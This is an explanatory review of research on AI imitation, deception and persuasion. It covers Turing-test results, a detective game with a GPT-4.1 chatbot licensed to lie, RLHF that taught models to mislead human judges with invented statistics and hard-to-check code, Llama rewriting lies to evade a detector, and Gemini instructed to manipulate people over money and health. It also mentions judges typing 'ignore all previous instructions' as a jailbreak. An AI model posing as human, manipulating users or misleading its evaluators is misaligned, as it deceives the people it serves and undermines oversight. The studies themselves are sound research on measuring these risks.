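If judges could not tell GPT-4.5 from a person, they would choose it as the human about half the time. The judges chose it 73% of the time, so they must have responded to some real difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it, which is what the negative d-prime means. Reversing all their verdicts would have made them right 73% of the time, almost as often as they were right about ELIZA.

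LLaMa's 56% is closer to chance, but it averages two different results. The students chose LLaMa as the human 45% of the time, and the online workers did so 65% of the time. The workers' rate is significantly above chance, so only the students' result is consistent with judges being unable to tell LLaMa from a person.

A result that does not differ significantly from 50% may only mean that the test was small. Online workers chose GPT-4.5 without the persona as the human in 42% of 76 games, which was not significantly below chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 53%, so the judges may have had considerable ability to detect it. If a machine passes whenever it does not score significantly below 50%, a laboratory can make passing easier by running fewer games.

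*Beyond pass or fail* shows how a judge can do worse than chance. The researchers used short written answers, not conversations, and kept only correct ones, so mistakes about the story could not reveal the writer. GPT-4's answers were usually longer than people's. When GPT-4 acted as the judge and had to pick the AI's answer, it tended to pick the longer one and scored above chance. When it had to pick the human's answer, it again tended to pick the longer one, and its d-prime was −1.11. (The study omits the √2 correction for two-alternative trials, which would make this about −0.78.)

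Human judges in the same study did better than chance, but by a smaller margin against GPT-5 than against GPT-4. They still treated length as a clue, although GPT-5's answers were no longer noticeably longer than people's. A simple statistical model using features such as punctuation and typing errors separated GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy. The researchers say judges may perform poorly either because the text contains no usable evidence of its source or because they fail to use evidence that is there.

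### "More human than human"

Jones and Bergen explain the 73% by saying that judges compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and that a machine can match their idea of a person better than a real person does. Judges made small talk in 61% of games, asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in half, and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the style of the language, and some cited a gut feeling. Judges were more often right when they chose a witness as the human because it didn't know something.

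The human witnesses were also trying to seem human, but nobody had given them a tested persona. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who used slang. A control in which two people compete, one of them with the persona prompt, would show how much the persona helps.

People also differ in how human they seem. If two people competed repeatedly, one might win well over half the games because of personality or writing style, without being more human than the other. On this view, GPT-4.5 resembles an unusually convincing human witness. That ability would be useful to a scammer, but it is different from being indistinguishable from the people in the test.

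### Following Turing's instructions

Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, found almost the opposite with GPT-4-Turbo. At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, 36 of 37 interrogators (97%) identified the computer. These games had no time limit and lasted 14 minutes on average.

Temtsin and colleagues also ran Turing's benchmark game, in which a man pretends to be a woman and the interrogator has to say which witness is which. In their interpretation, a machine passes if interrogators identify it no more often than they identify the man. Sixteen of 37 interrogators (43%) identified the man, so GPT-4-Turbo clearly failed.

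The man-and-woman game provides a particularly useful benchmark for studying deception because it compares the machine with a person who is also lying. In Jones and Bergen's test, the human witness only has to be honest. Temtsin and colleagues measured a benchmark of 43%, which did not differ significantly from 50%, so they suggest that future tests could skip the game and use 50%. But their figure comes from only 37 games, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 59%.

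Other tests have used a much lower pass mark. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. In 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test by this standard. Temtsin and colleagues object that Turing was making a prediction, not setting a pass mark. If fooling 30% of judges were enough, both GPT-4.5 and LLaMa would have passed without the persona, even though judges could tell them from people.

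There is little evidence that GPT-4-Turbo failed because the games had no time limit. Longer games were not significantly more or less likely to end in a correct verdict, although interrogators chose when to stop and may have stopped early in the easiest cases. Jones and Bergen's judges also failed to identify the persona models after 15 minutes.

The prompt may matter more than the setting. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to write formally, in no more than two sentences, while frequently making grammatical errors. This odd combination is quite unlike the slang-using persona. The model matters too. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reports a live test in which judges always identified GPT-3.5-Turbo but sometimes failed to identify LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct with its safeguards disabled. Running the persona prompt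 in the Canterbury laboratory would help separate the effect of the prompt from that of the setting.

### Reading the conversation afterwards

Researchers can recover some of the advantages of a fixed stimulus by giving transcripts of finished conversations to new judges, who are people in a displaced Turing test and machines in an inverted one. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues used both methods in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), with 500 transcripts from an earlier experiment in which each interrogator spoke to a single witness. About ten undergraduates read each transcript.

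The original interrogators were right 64.8% of the time, compared with 48.6% for the undergraduates, 36.4% for GPT-4 and 31.4% for GPT-3.5. The undergraduates judged real people to be human 58% of the time and the best GPT-4 witness 78% of the time, which gives a d-prime of −0.57. They still recognised ELIZA as a machine 85% of the time, so they were not simply guessing.

The result suggests that probing helps but does not show how much. Rathi and colleagues point out that the original interrogators came from social media, while the readers were students. The readers also could not see the witnesses' response times, and they may have paid less attention to a conversation they had not taken part in.

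Readers did worse on longer transcripts, possibly because the original interrogators could end a conversation early. Interrogators who quickly found convincing evidence would have left short transcripts containing it, while those who were still unsure would have left longer ones.

*Inverse Turing Bench*, by contrast, found machine judges more accurate than human ones. It tests newer models on 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, and the model must pick the conversation with the human witness. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time and GPT-5.5 76%, compared with 55% for the original interrogators. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, reached 89%. The conversations therefore contained a good deal of evidence that the interrogators had missed.

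The persona made the language models less accurate judges, as well as the humans. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell from 96% without the persona to 59% with it, and GPT-5.5's fell by a similar amount. The human interrogators' accuracy fell from 69% to 40%. GPTZero's accuracy did not change much, but it identified ELIZA only 59% of the time, perhaps because ELIZA's text does not resemble a modern language model's. The best judges were newer than the models they judged and may have seen similar output in training, so they might do worse against current systems.

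Given these results, it is risky to call a system indistinguishable from a human without saying who or what is judging. A person reading a conversation on social media is in much the same position as the undergraduates, while a platform can run a detector on the same text.

### Spoken dialogues and the 50% pass mark

*Human or Machine?* tests nine systems that take in and produce speech. Volunteers recorded conversations with them that typically lasted 20 to 60 seconds. On a game website, 397 participants then made 2,968 judgments about whether the second speaker in a recording was human or a machine. They could not ask questions, so this is a displaced test rather than a live one.

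Listeners judged the nine systems to be human in only 7% to 31% of trials. The researchers had removed recordings in which a system revealed its identity. They had also removed many human conversations with interruptions, because many systems could not yet interrupt as people do. Both choices probably helped the systems. The systems followed the conversation well, but their rhythm and emotional expression were often unconvincing. The researchers collected the judgments by September 2025, so newer systems may do better.

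Listeners accepted real human speakers as human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. A perfect imitation should match these rates, so 50% is a poor pass mark. A system accepted half the time in English would have a d-prime of 1.13 relative to real speakers, which means listeners could still tell the two apart fairly well. The same acceptance rate in Chinese would give a d-prime of 0.52.

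A pass mark of 50% can also be too high. If suspicious judges accepted only 45% of real people, a perfect imitation would probably fall short of it. When judges hear one speaker at a time, the natural pass mark is therefore the rate at which the same judges accept real people. In a three-party test, where general suspicion doesn't affect the result, 50% makes more sense.

Text tests with a single witness have the same problem. In an earlier experiment that Rathi and colleagues describe, judges labeled GPT-4 human 54% of the time and real people human 67% of the time. GPT-4 passed the 50% mark, but the judges' d-prime was about 0.34.

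The pass mark also depends on who the judges are. In *Human or Machine?*, the participants most familiar with AI were 78.8% accurate and the least familiar 64.2%. If neither group favoured one answer, these figures correspond to a d-prime of 1.60 and 0.73. Younger participants also did better, so familiarity may not explain the whole gap. Knowing more about language models had no consistent effect in Jones and Bergen's test. In *Beyond pass or fail*, frequent chatbot users were better at identifying GPT-5's answers when asked to find the AI, but not when asked to find the human.

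### Adversarial judges

A model trained on enormous amounts of human writing is well suited to small talk. Jones and Bergen's judges were most accurate when they said something strange or tried a jailbreak, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective strategies. The people who tried jailbreaks may have been better judges anyway, so these results do not prove that the strategies themselves worked. Randomly assigning strategies to judges could settle this.

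Jones and Bergen also suggest recruiting experts, paying judges for correct answers, and letting them practise with feedback. *Dual Turing Test* (2025) proposes a blind test with several rounds and minimum standards for answer quality. These standards could prevent a machine from passing with short, evasive replies, but they might also penalise people who write that way.

An adversarial test needs a check on false accusations, because judges determined to expose a machine may also accuse people. *Does the Adversarial Turing Test Exist?*, a post that the forum LessWrong automatically rejected for relying on a language model, proposes a sensible control. Some panels would contain three people and one AI, others would contain four people, and judges would not know how many AIs to expect. The all-human panels would show how often judges accuse people when no AI is present. But under the post's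 criterion, an AI would pass if judges did not accuse it significantly more often than people, which again makes small tests easier to pass.

Models can also do the questioning. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026), nine language models tried to expose other models that were imitating them or one another. None went past ten rounds, so removing a limit does not ensure that a judge will ask more questions.

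Harder questioning changes what the test measures, just as using expert listeners does in a listening test. A system that experts detect may still fool someone who has no reason to suspect a machine. Even Jones and Bergen's judges knew that one of the two witnesses was an AI, whereas most people chatting online don't know whether an AI is involved.

### Passing as human and lying about other things

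Jones told UC San Diego that the test is "a game about lying for the models", and that they seem to be very good at it. The models lie about being human, and one playing a student may also invent a job or a hobby. But the judge usually has no way to check these details and loses nothing by believing them. A pass is therefore little evidence that a judge would accept a false medical claim or a fraudulent investment. *RogueAI* (2026) responds to the limits of the imitation game by asking players to find a deceptive AI instead of a machine posing as a person.

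Failing to pass does not provide much reassurance either. Zhang and colleagues found that the ability to imitate people correlated little with conventional measures of AI performance, so a poor imitator may be very capable in other ways.

The two abilities are partly connected, though. *A moral Turing test* asked people to read justifications for moral and other choices, guess whether a person or a language model had written each one, and say whether they agreed with it. Their guesses were better than chance but less than 75% accurate. They were less likely to agree with a justification if they believed an AI had written it, whether or not one had. A machine that passes as human may avoid this effect, which could make people more likely to accept its claims, including false ones.

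## Testing whether judges notice falsehood

Any flaws that would give away a synthetic voice are in the clip itself, so a listener with a good enough ear could in principle find them. A false statement may contain no such evidence. "The bridge opened in 1932" and "The bridge opened in 1934" read equally well, and studying them more closely will not reveal which is true. The judge has to know the date already or have the time and means to look it up.

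The methods of listening tests apply only partly to falsehood, because signal detection theory assumes that every judge gets some impression of fakeness from every stimulus. Suppose judges have to pick the true date from two, and a quarter of them know it while the rest guess. They will be right 25% + 37.5% = 62.5% of the time, which converts to a d-prime of 0.45. But no individual judge has that sensitivity, since a quarter of them are certain and the others have nothing to go on. The figure would also change with the topic, and giving judges a search engine would change it even if the model wrote the same sentences.

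A liar may still dodge a question or contradict an earlier answer, and a judge could notice this without knowing the facts. An honest mistake may not produce any such signs, because the speaker isn't hiding anything. Psychologists have spent decades measuring how well people use these signs to detect lies.

### People judging people

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 reports with 24,483 judges. In a typical experiment, about 40 people each judged 16 short statements by strangers, half of them lies. Judges were right 54% of the time on average. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, which corresponds to a criterion of about +0.17, a bias towards answering "true". The mean d-prime was 0.24.

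Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which judges had special training, knew the speaker, or had an aid such as a polygraph. The 54% figure is therefore a baseline for judging a stranger's words and manner without help. It does not show how often lies succeed in everyday life. Judges who saw silent video did little better than chance, but those who read transcripts did better, and not significantly worse than those who saw and heard the speaker. A text-only test of chatbots may therefore lose little. Judges who talked with the speaker were not significantly better at telling lies from truths than those who only watched.

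Individuals hardly differ in their ability to detect lies. Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar*, combined 108 studies and found that police officers, courtroom judges and psychologists were no more accurate than other people. In a later analysis, reported in Science News' *Lie defectives*, Bond and DePaulo found that the best individual scores, about 75%, were no higher than the best scores expected from guessing.

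Researchers disagree about why people are so bad at detecting lies. Levine (2018) notes that people everywhere believe liars avoid eye contact, which suggests that judges look for the wrong cues. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) instead attributes the failure mainly to weak cues. It finds that judges rely largely on valid cues, but that these differ little between liars and honest people. Training could help people judge an AI system if they look for the wrong cues, but it can do little if there are hardly any cues to find.

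Researchers also disagree about why judges lean towards "true". Bond and DePaulo attribute the lean partly to a double standard. People excuse their own lies but imagine other liars as tormented and ashamed, so they hesitate to accuse someone who seems calm. The communication researcher Timothy Levine proposes truth-default theory, which holds that people normally believe what they hear without considering whether it is false. Levine recalls that in his first experiment, even judges whom the researchers had made suspicious believed most statements. If reluctance to insult a person protects human liars, it should protect chatbots less, but all of this evidence comes from people judging people.

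Truth-default theory also casts doubt on the usual experiment, in which half of the statements are lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data with this problem in mind. Judges who recognise 61% of truths and 47% of lies are right about 60% of the time if one statement in ten is a lie, but only about 48% of the time if nine in ten are. Their d-prime is the same in both cases, so an accuracy figure means little unless the researchers also report the share of lies.

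A second objection is that the experiments exclude the best methods of detection, which Markowitz and Levine (2026) identify in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* as evidence and confessions. Their own study also gave the judges no evidence to check. Four language models judged 700 statements, with or without access to academic papers on one of seven theories of deception. Accuracy was 54.5% with the papers and 54.6% without. But models with papers on truth-default theory called 88% of statements true, compared with 32% for models with papers on the verifiability approach, which holds that honest people give details someone could check. The choice of theory therefore greatly changed the models' criterion without making them noticeably more accurate.

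### Two chatbots, one licensed to lie

*RogueAI* studies a case closer to AI deception. At an Italian science festival, visitors played a detective game against two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In one case, someone had sent an insulting email from the festival's account, and both chatbots were suspects. The prompt told one chatbot to be truthful and allowed the other to lie. Players knew this, but not which was which. They could ask each chatbot up to four questions before choosing which one to shut down. Neither chatbot saw the other's conversation.

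Players started 467 games and finished 415. They identified the deceptive chatbot in 235 of the finished games, or 56.6%. Each game offered two suspects, so the formula for two-alternative trials gives a d-prime of √2 × z(0.566), or about 0.24. Guessing would give a result at least this far from 50% about seven times in a thousand (p ≈ 0.007), so players had some ability to spot the deceptive chatbot. This holds even if some people played several times, because the game reassigned the roles at random each time.

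RogueAI's d-prime happens to equal the mean in Bond and DePaulo's studies. Its percentage correct is higher only because two-alternative trials are easier. The stories, the judges and the opportunity to ask questions all differed, so the match doesn't show that GPT-4.1 lies about as well as a person.

Asking more questions did not improve accuracy. Players who used all eight questions were right 56.4% of the time. In about 65% of games, players asked both chatbots nearly the same questions, but this did not clearly improve accuracy. Players who accused a chatbot directly were right 50.6% of the time, compared with 60.2% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.06). Questions about specific facts, such as access logs, did not improve accuracy either. Both chatbots knew the shared facts of the case, and the players had no outside record to check the answers against.

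The deceptive chatbot nevertheless differed from the truthful one in style. It asked the player three times as many questions, hedged in 30% of its answers compared with 17%, and wrote slightly less. A simple statistical classifier using these features and the number of ellipses identified it in 75.6% of games, for a d-prime of about 0.98. Picking the chatbot that wrote fewer words would have been right 60.8% of the time.

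This shows that the conversations contained useful evidence that players missed or failed to use. Whether people are poor judges of such evidence is less clear, because the classifier learned from hundreds of games labelled with the correct answers, whereas a player had to decide after at most eight questions, usually with no earlier game to learn from. Players might have done much better if they had received the same examples, or just a hint to count the chatbot's questions.

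The results are less conclusive about the models. In the email case, the prompt told the deceptive chatbot to divert the conversation if the player asked how it had sent the message. Its habit of answering with a question may therefore come from that instruction rather than from how language models generally lie. The researchers tested the classifier on games it had not learned from, but those games used the same prompts. The clue could disappear with a different prompt or a newer model.

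The game also doesn't show which statements fooled people. The deceptive chatbot could tell the truth whenever that served it better, so a player might fail without believing a false statement. The honest chatbot also sometimes had reason to seem evasive. In a case about stolen bank passwords, it was supposed to be embarrassed about having been shut down for an hour and to mention this only if the player asked about that time. Players who picked the wrong suspect in that case may have noticed real evasion and mistaken it for a sign of guilt.

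Accuracy was lowest, at 46.7%, in a third case where the deceptive chatbot also impersonated a superhero. The differences between the cases were not significant (p = 0.14), so this is only weak evidence that a false identity makes lies harder to detect.

### Training on human approval

Judges can also accept false answers from a model that nobody has told to lie. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examines reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers using this method usually train a reward model to predict which answers people will approve of, then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If people approve of some wrong answers, the language model may learn to make its mistakes more convincing.

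In the reading task, judges saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, judges had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on tests they wrote. Wen and colleagues recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew the programming language, and paid them more for correct verdicts.

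The table compares judges' verdicts on each model before and after training. The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task, one built for that task and one built from people's general preferences between chatbots. For programming, they approximated human approval by rewarding programs that passed the two easiest tests.

| Task | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | All verdicts that were wrong, before → after |
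|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The false-positive rate (the share of wrong outputs that judges accepted) rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first row and 18.3 in the last. The models' actual performance hardly improved. The judges put in at least as much effort, using the full three minutes for both versions in the reading task and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

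A false-positive rate is a fooling rate, so it could rise merely because judges had become more lenient, but leniency can't fully explain the first row. The model was right about half the time, so a judge who accepted every answer would have been wrong about half the time. Wen and colleagues found that their judges were wrong 58.5% of the time, so the judges must have done worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

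After training, the reading model invented statistics that judges found authoritative and argued consistently for one answer. The earlier version had sometimes ended up defending the other answer. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow but often passed every test the judges wrote. Mistakes were harder to notice because the arguments and code lacked the faults that judges usually looked for.

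Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, later challenged the claim that ordinary training had caused this. They inspected the code and found that the reward models for the reading task were never given the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check it. The language model was given only the beginning of each passage during training. Using GPT-4o, they estimated that this was too little to determine the right answer in about 88% of cases, where the model could still learn to be persuasive but could hardly learn to be right.

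Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading experiment with the general reward model. They used a newer language model, gave it and the reward model the full passages, and asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the difference in accuracy, but changing the language model or the prompts also mattered.

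In a reply that the critics published, the original researchers defended the incomplete information as a simulation of real judges, who cannot check a long document in a few minutes. They also said that popular training software commonly cuts texts short. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment as a study of what flawed feedback can do. But the missing passages make the result weaker evidence about training in which developers supply the full text, and the original paper had not mentioned that any were missing.

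The critics did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether people would have accepted fewer wrong answers from the corrected model. They also did not rerun the programming experiment, although they found that about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short there too. The judges' verdicts are not in dispute, and the experiment still shows that the same group of judges, with the same time limit, can accept far more wrong answers from one version of a model than from another that is about equally accurate. Both models were small even for 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

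### Rewriting lies and truths

A language model can also disguise somebody else's lies. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) compared people with Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. Both rewrote short personal stories, some true and some deceptive, so that an automatic lie detector would reach the opposite verdict. The rewrites had to keep the meaning and roughly the same length. Both had up to ten attempts and saw the detector's verdict after each one.

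Llama made 90.6% of the lies look truthful, compared with 52.7% for people, but it made only 4.2% of the truths look deceptive, compared with 52.2% for people. People increased sensory detail relative to words about thinking when they wanted a lie to look true, and decreased it when they wanted a truth to look false. Llama increased it in both cases, which helped it make lies look true but badly hurt its attempts to make truths look false.

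Paraphrasing alone accounted for part of the model's success. When the researchers asked it only to paraphrase, without mentioning deception, 35.4% of the lies passed as truthful after one attempt, compared with 53.8% when they told it to deceive. Some of the paraphrasing effect may be regression to the mean, because the researchers had chosen only stories that the detector classified correctly and with high confidence.

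The detector judged almost all of Llama's rewrites truthful. Its overall accuracy hides Llama's one-sided skill. Accuracy was 46% on Llama's rewrites and 48% on people's, which suggests that the two were about equally good at fooling the detector. The detector still tended to give Llama's truths higher truthfulness scores than its lies, so a stricter threshold would have caught some of the lies.

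The study tested the rewritten lies against a machine detector, not against people. Human judges, who miss about half of ordinary lies, may not use the features that Llama removed. Still, the result suggests that a deceptive chatbot might remove the stylistic clues in RogueAI by rewriting its answers before sending them. The study used only one detector and one set of instructions to one model, so the failure to make truths look false may not apply to other models.

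### Controls for a falsehood test

A test of whether judges notice falsehood should include honest errors as well as deliberate lies. If it contains only lies and true answers, a good score could mean that judges recognised either false claims or evasive writing. Researchers could collect questions that a model gets wrong while trying to be right, then instruct it to defend the same wrong answers deliberately. If judges reject 60% of the lies and 40% of the honest errors, the 20-point gap comes from how the model presented the claims, since the claims themselves are the same. If judges reject both equally often, they can't distinguish the lies from the honest errors.

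The test also needs true claims that are surprising. Venus takes longer to turn once on its axis than to go round the Sun, and many people who don't know this will probably call it false. Suppose a judge rejects 70% of surprising claims and 20% of ordinary ones, whether or not they are true. If all the lies in the test are surprising and all the truths are ordinary, the judge's d-prime is 1.37, but only because the judge tends to reject surprising claims. If half of the lies and half of the truths are surprising, the judge rejects 45% of each and d-prime is zero. Researchers can have a pilot group rate how surprising each claim seems, then choose lies and truths with similar ratings.

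Judges should also state how confident they are. Someone who is certain of a false medical claim is probably more likely to act on it than someone who is barely persuaded, though measuring actions requires a different kind of experiment. Wen and colleagues found that training increased the share of wrong answers that judges accepted with 100% confidence in the reading task. In the programming task, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence.

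Payment can distort judges' reports of their confidence. For each program, Wen and colleagues paid $9 for a correct verdict at full confidence and $1 for a wrong one. At 75% confidence, they paid $4 and $2. A judge who thought a verdict had a 75% chance of being right could expect $7.00 for claiming certainty and $3.50 for reporting 75%. Even a judge who was guessing would earn more on average by claiming certainty. The researchers had deliberately discouraged answers of 50%, and they warn readers not to treat the reports as true probabilities.

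A quadratic penalty avoids this problem. The judge loses an amount proportional to the square of the gap between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. A judge who is 75% sure loses 0.25 on average by reporting 100%, but only about 0.19 (0.75 × 0.0625 + 0.25 × 0.5625) by reporting 75%. Under this penalty, honest reporting is the best strategy. Even honestly reported confidence can't replace the ground truth, since Aamodt and Custer found no significant relation between judges' confidence and their accuracy in detecting lies.

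Finally, researchers have to control how much judges can check. In the reading task by Wen and colleagues, passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,750 words, which would take 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Judges had the whole passage but only three minutes, so the results don't measure how often a careful reader would accept the same answers.

Judges' tools can affect their accuracy as much as the time they have. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judged statements with the help of an automatic lie detector. Accuracy was measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen truth, so guessing gives 0.5. People with an accurate detector reached 0.76, and people with a poor one reached 0.57. If the scores for lies and truths follow normal curves of equal width, these correspond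 to a d-prime of about 1.0 and 0.25. But the accurate detector alone scored 0.90, so people lost much of its benefit by overruling it.

The simplest control is to give the same answers to two randomly assigned groups of judges, one that can search the web for a fixed time and one that cannot. Suppose one model's lies fool 60% of judges who can't search and 20% of those who can, while another's fool 45% and 40%. The second model is more dangerous to people who check, even though the first fools more of those who don't. Researchers should also record what the searchers read, because a search page may include an AI-written summary that repeats the same false claim.

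## Measuring persuasion by change in belief and behaviour

A participant in a persuasion experiment gives her opinion, talks to a chatbot or reads some arguments, and gives her opinion again. Unlike the judges in the earlier tests, she doesn't have to detect anything. If her answer changes, the chatbot or the arguments may have persuaded her, or she may have changed her mind only because she spent ten minutes thinking about the question.

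Researchers therefore compare groups. In the finance experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, some people put most of their money in one fund and then talked to a chatbot that promoted the other. When the chatbot had instructions to use manipulative cues, 65% of them switched. Among similar people who read cards promoting the other fund, 35% switched. The chatbot's effect relative to the cards was 30 percentage points. Nobody can tell which of the chatbot group's switchers would also have switched after reading the cards, so the result describes the group rather than any one person.

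### Rated and measured persuasiveness

Asking people how persuasive a message is would be much cheaper than measuring its effect, and campaign designers often do this to choose between drafts. The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 pairs of messages with both ratings and measured effects. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58% of pairs, which was not significantly better than chance.

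Dillard, Weber and Vail had reached a more favourable conclusion in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (2007). They combined 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between people's ratings and their attitudes, after adjusting for measurement error. O'Keefe objects that such correlations compare people, whereas a campaign designer needs to compare messages.

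Suppose three people read message A, rate it 9, 6 and 3 out of 10, and move 8, 5 and 2 points towards its position. Three others read message B, rate it 8, 5 and 2, and move 9, 6 and 3 points. Across all six people, the correlation between rating and movement is 0.92. Yet A has the higher average rating (6 against 5), while B's readers move further on average (6 points against 5).

The dispute is not settled. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* cites newer randomised research in which anti-vaping advertisements that people rated as more persuasive also did more to reduce their later susceptibility to vaping. Attitudes seem to be a safer substitute for behaviour than ratings of persuasiveness are. In *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, a review of 317 studies, O'Keefe found that the relative effects of different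 messages were very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

Reviews of AI persuasion have had to mix these outcomes. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons between language models and people, from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, which is negligible. But some comparisons measured attitude change or policy support, others intentions or whether people followed advice, and two measured only how effective people thought a vaccination message was.

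Hölbling and colleagues used ratings only when a study had no measure closer to belief or behaviour. Even so, they estimated that about 76% of the variation between results came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. Differences in outcome measure, topic, format and model may explain part of this variation. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7, so the average is of little use for judging current systems.

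### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

Akbulut and colleagues measured both beliefs and behaviour. They tested Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, finance and health in each of three countries (Britain, the United States and India), with 10,101 participants in total. About a third of the participants talked to a version instructed to use manipulative cues, another third talked to a version with a covert goal but no such instructions, and the rest read one-sided information cards. The conversations lasted at least five exchanges. All participants rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation or reading.

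Participants then decided whether to act on their views. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate some of their bonus ($3 in the United States) to a campaigning non-profit. In the finance experiments, they could ask to consult an adviser and stake an extra $1 on their chosen investment strategy, with a chance of doubling it or losing half. In the health experiments, they could also ask for advice, and could spend bonus money on a few days' supply of a food supplement. The non-profits, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants believed the choices were real until the researchers told them otherwise at the end.

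The study reports its effects as odds ratios. In the finance example, 327 people switched funds after talking to the manipulative version and 175 did not, so the odds of switching were 327/175, or 1.87. With the cards, the odds were 153/282, or 0.54, which gives an odds ratio of 3.44. The share of people who switched was 65% with the manipulative version and 35% with the cards, less than a twofold difference, so the odds ratio doesn't mean that 3.44 times as many people switched.

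In each cell of the table, the first number is for the version instructed to manipulate, and the second is for the version with only a covert goal. "Strengthened" refers to people who were neutral or already leaned towards the chatbot's position, and "reversed" to people who began on the other side.

| Outcome compared with the cards | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
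| Belief reversed | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Signed a petition or sought advice | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The cards were persuasive too, so a ratio of 1 means the chatbot was as persuasive as the cards, not that it had no effect. A high ratio does not show that the model's arguments were better. The researchers suggest that a conversation may have helped people engage more deeply with the technical details of the investments than the cards did.

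The effects on behaviour were mostly smaller than those on belief. In the policy experiments, 15% of people donated after talking to either version of the chatbot and 12% did after reading the cards, a difference that could be due to chance. The clearest effect on spending was in finance, where 62% of people staked money after talking to the manipulative version, compared with 52% after reading the cards. But people staked the money on whatever mix of funds they had chosen, so the increase may partly reflect greater confidence in their own decisions rather than agreement with the chatbot.

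In health and public policy, Indian participants were more likely than participants elsewhere to commit to some action, but less likely to have strengthened their beliefs. This comparison pools the chatbot and card groups, so it may reflect a general willingness to sign and donate more than any special susceptibility to AI.

### More manipulation, but not reliably more success

The version instructed to manipulate used far more manipulative cues in the policy conversations but was not significantly more persuasive in them. It did better in some other experiments. In finance, it strengthened the beliefs of 49% of the people who already leaned towards its position, compared with 42% for the other version. In health, it reversed the preferences of 55% of those who disagreed with its position, compared with 41%. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so we can't tell whether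 cues caused these differences.

People were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These correlations do not show that guilt backfires, because a model may try guilt only after someone has resisted its other arguments. The researchers also tested many combinations of cue and outcome without correcting for the number of tests, so some associations may be due to chance.

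Errors in counting cues may have hidden a stronger relationship between cues and persuasion, because such errors usually weaken a correlation. The language model that identified the cues was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set of difficult ones. The results are therefore good evidence that counting cues can't replace measuring persuasion, but weaker evidence that the cues themselves don't work.

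### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared the persuasive effects of chatbots and video advertisements in an experiment with 12,988 Americans. Some participants watched a 30- to 60-second advertisement arguing that immigrants without legal status should qualify for lower, in-state college fees. Others discussed the policy with one of four models, and a control group watched an unrelated video. Compared with the control group, the advertisement raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average.

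On the minimum wage, the chatbots shifted opinion 13.6 points against an increase. A technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page, so the researchers took an estimate from an earlier experiment and reweighted it to match the new participants. That gave the advertisement an estimated effect of 5.9 points, but this comparison is less reliable than the direct one on immigration.

A second experiment, with 6,157 people and no advertisement, tested newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion by an average of 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. The margins of error are wide because the effects varied considerably with the issue and the side the model argued, but Claude and Grok also ranked first and last in the first experiment.

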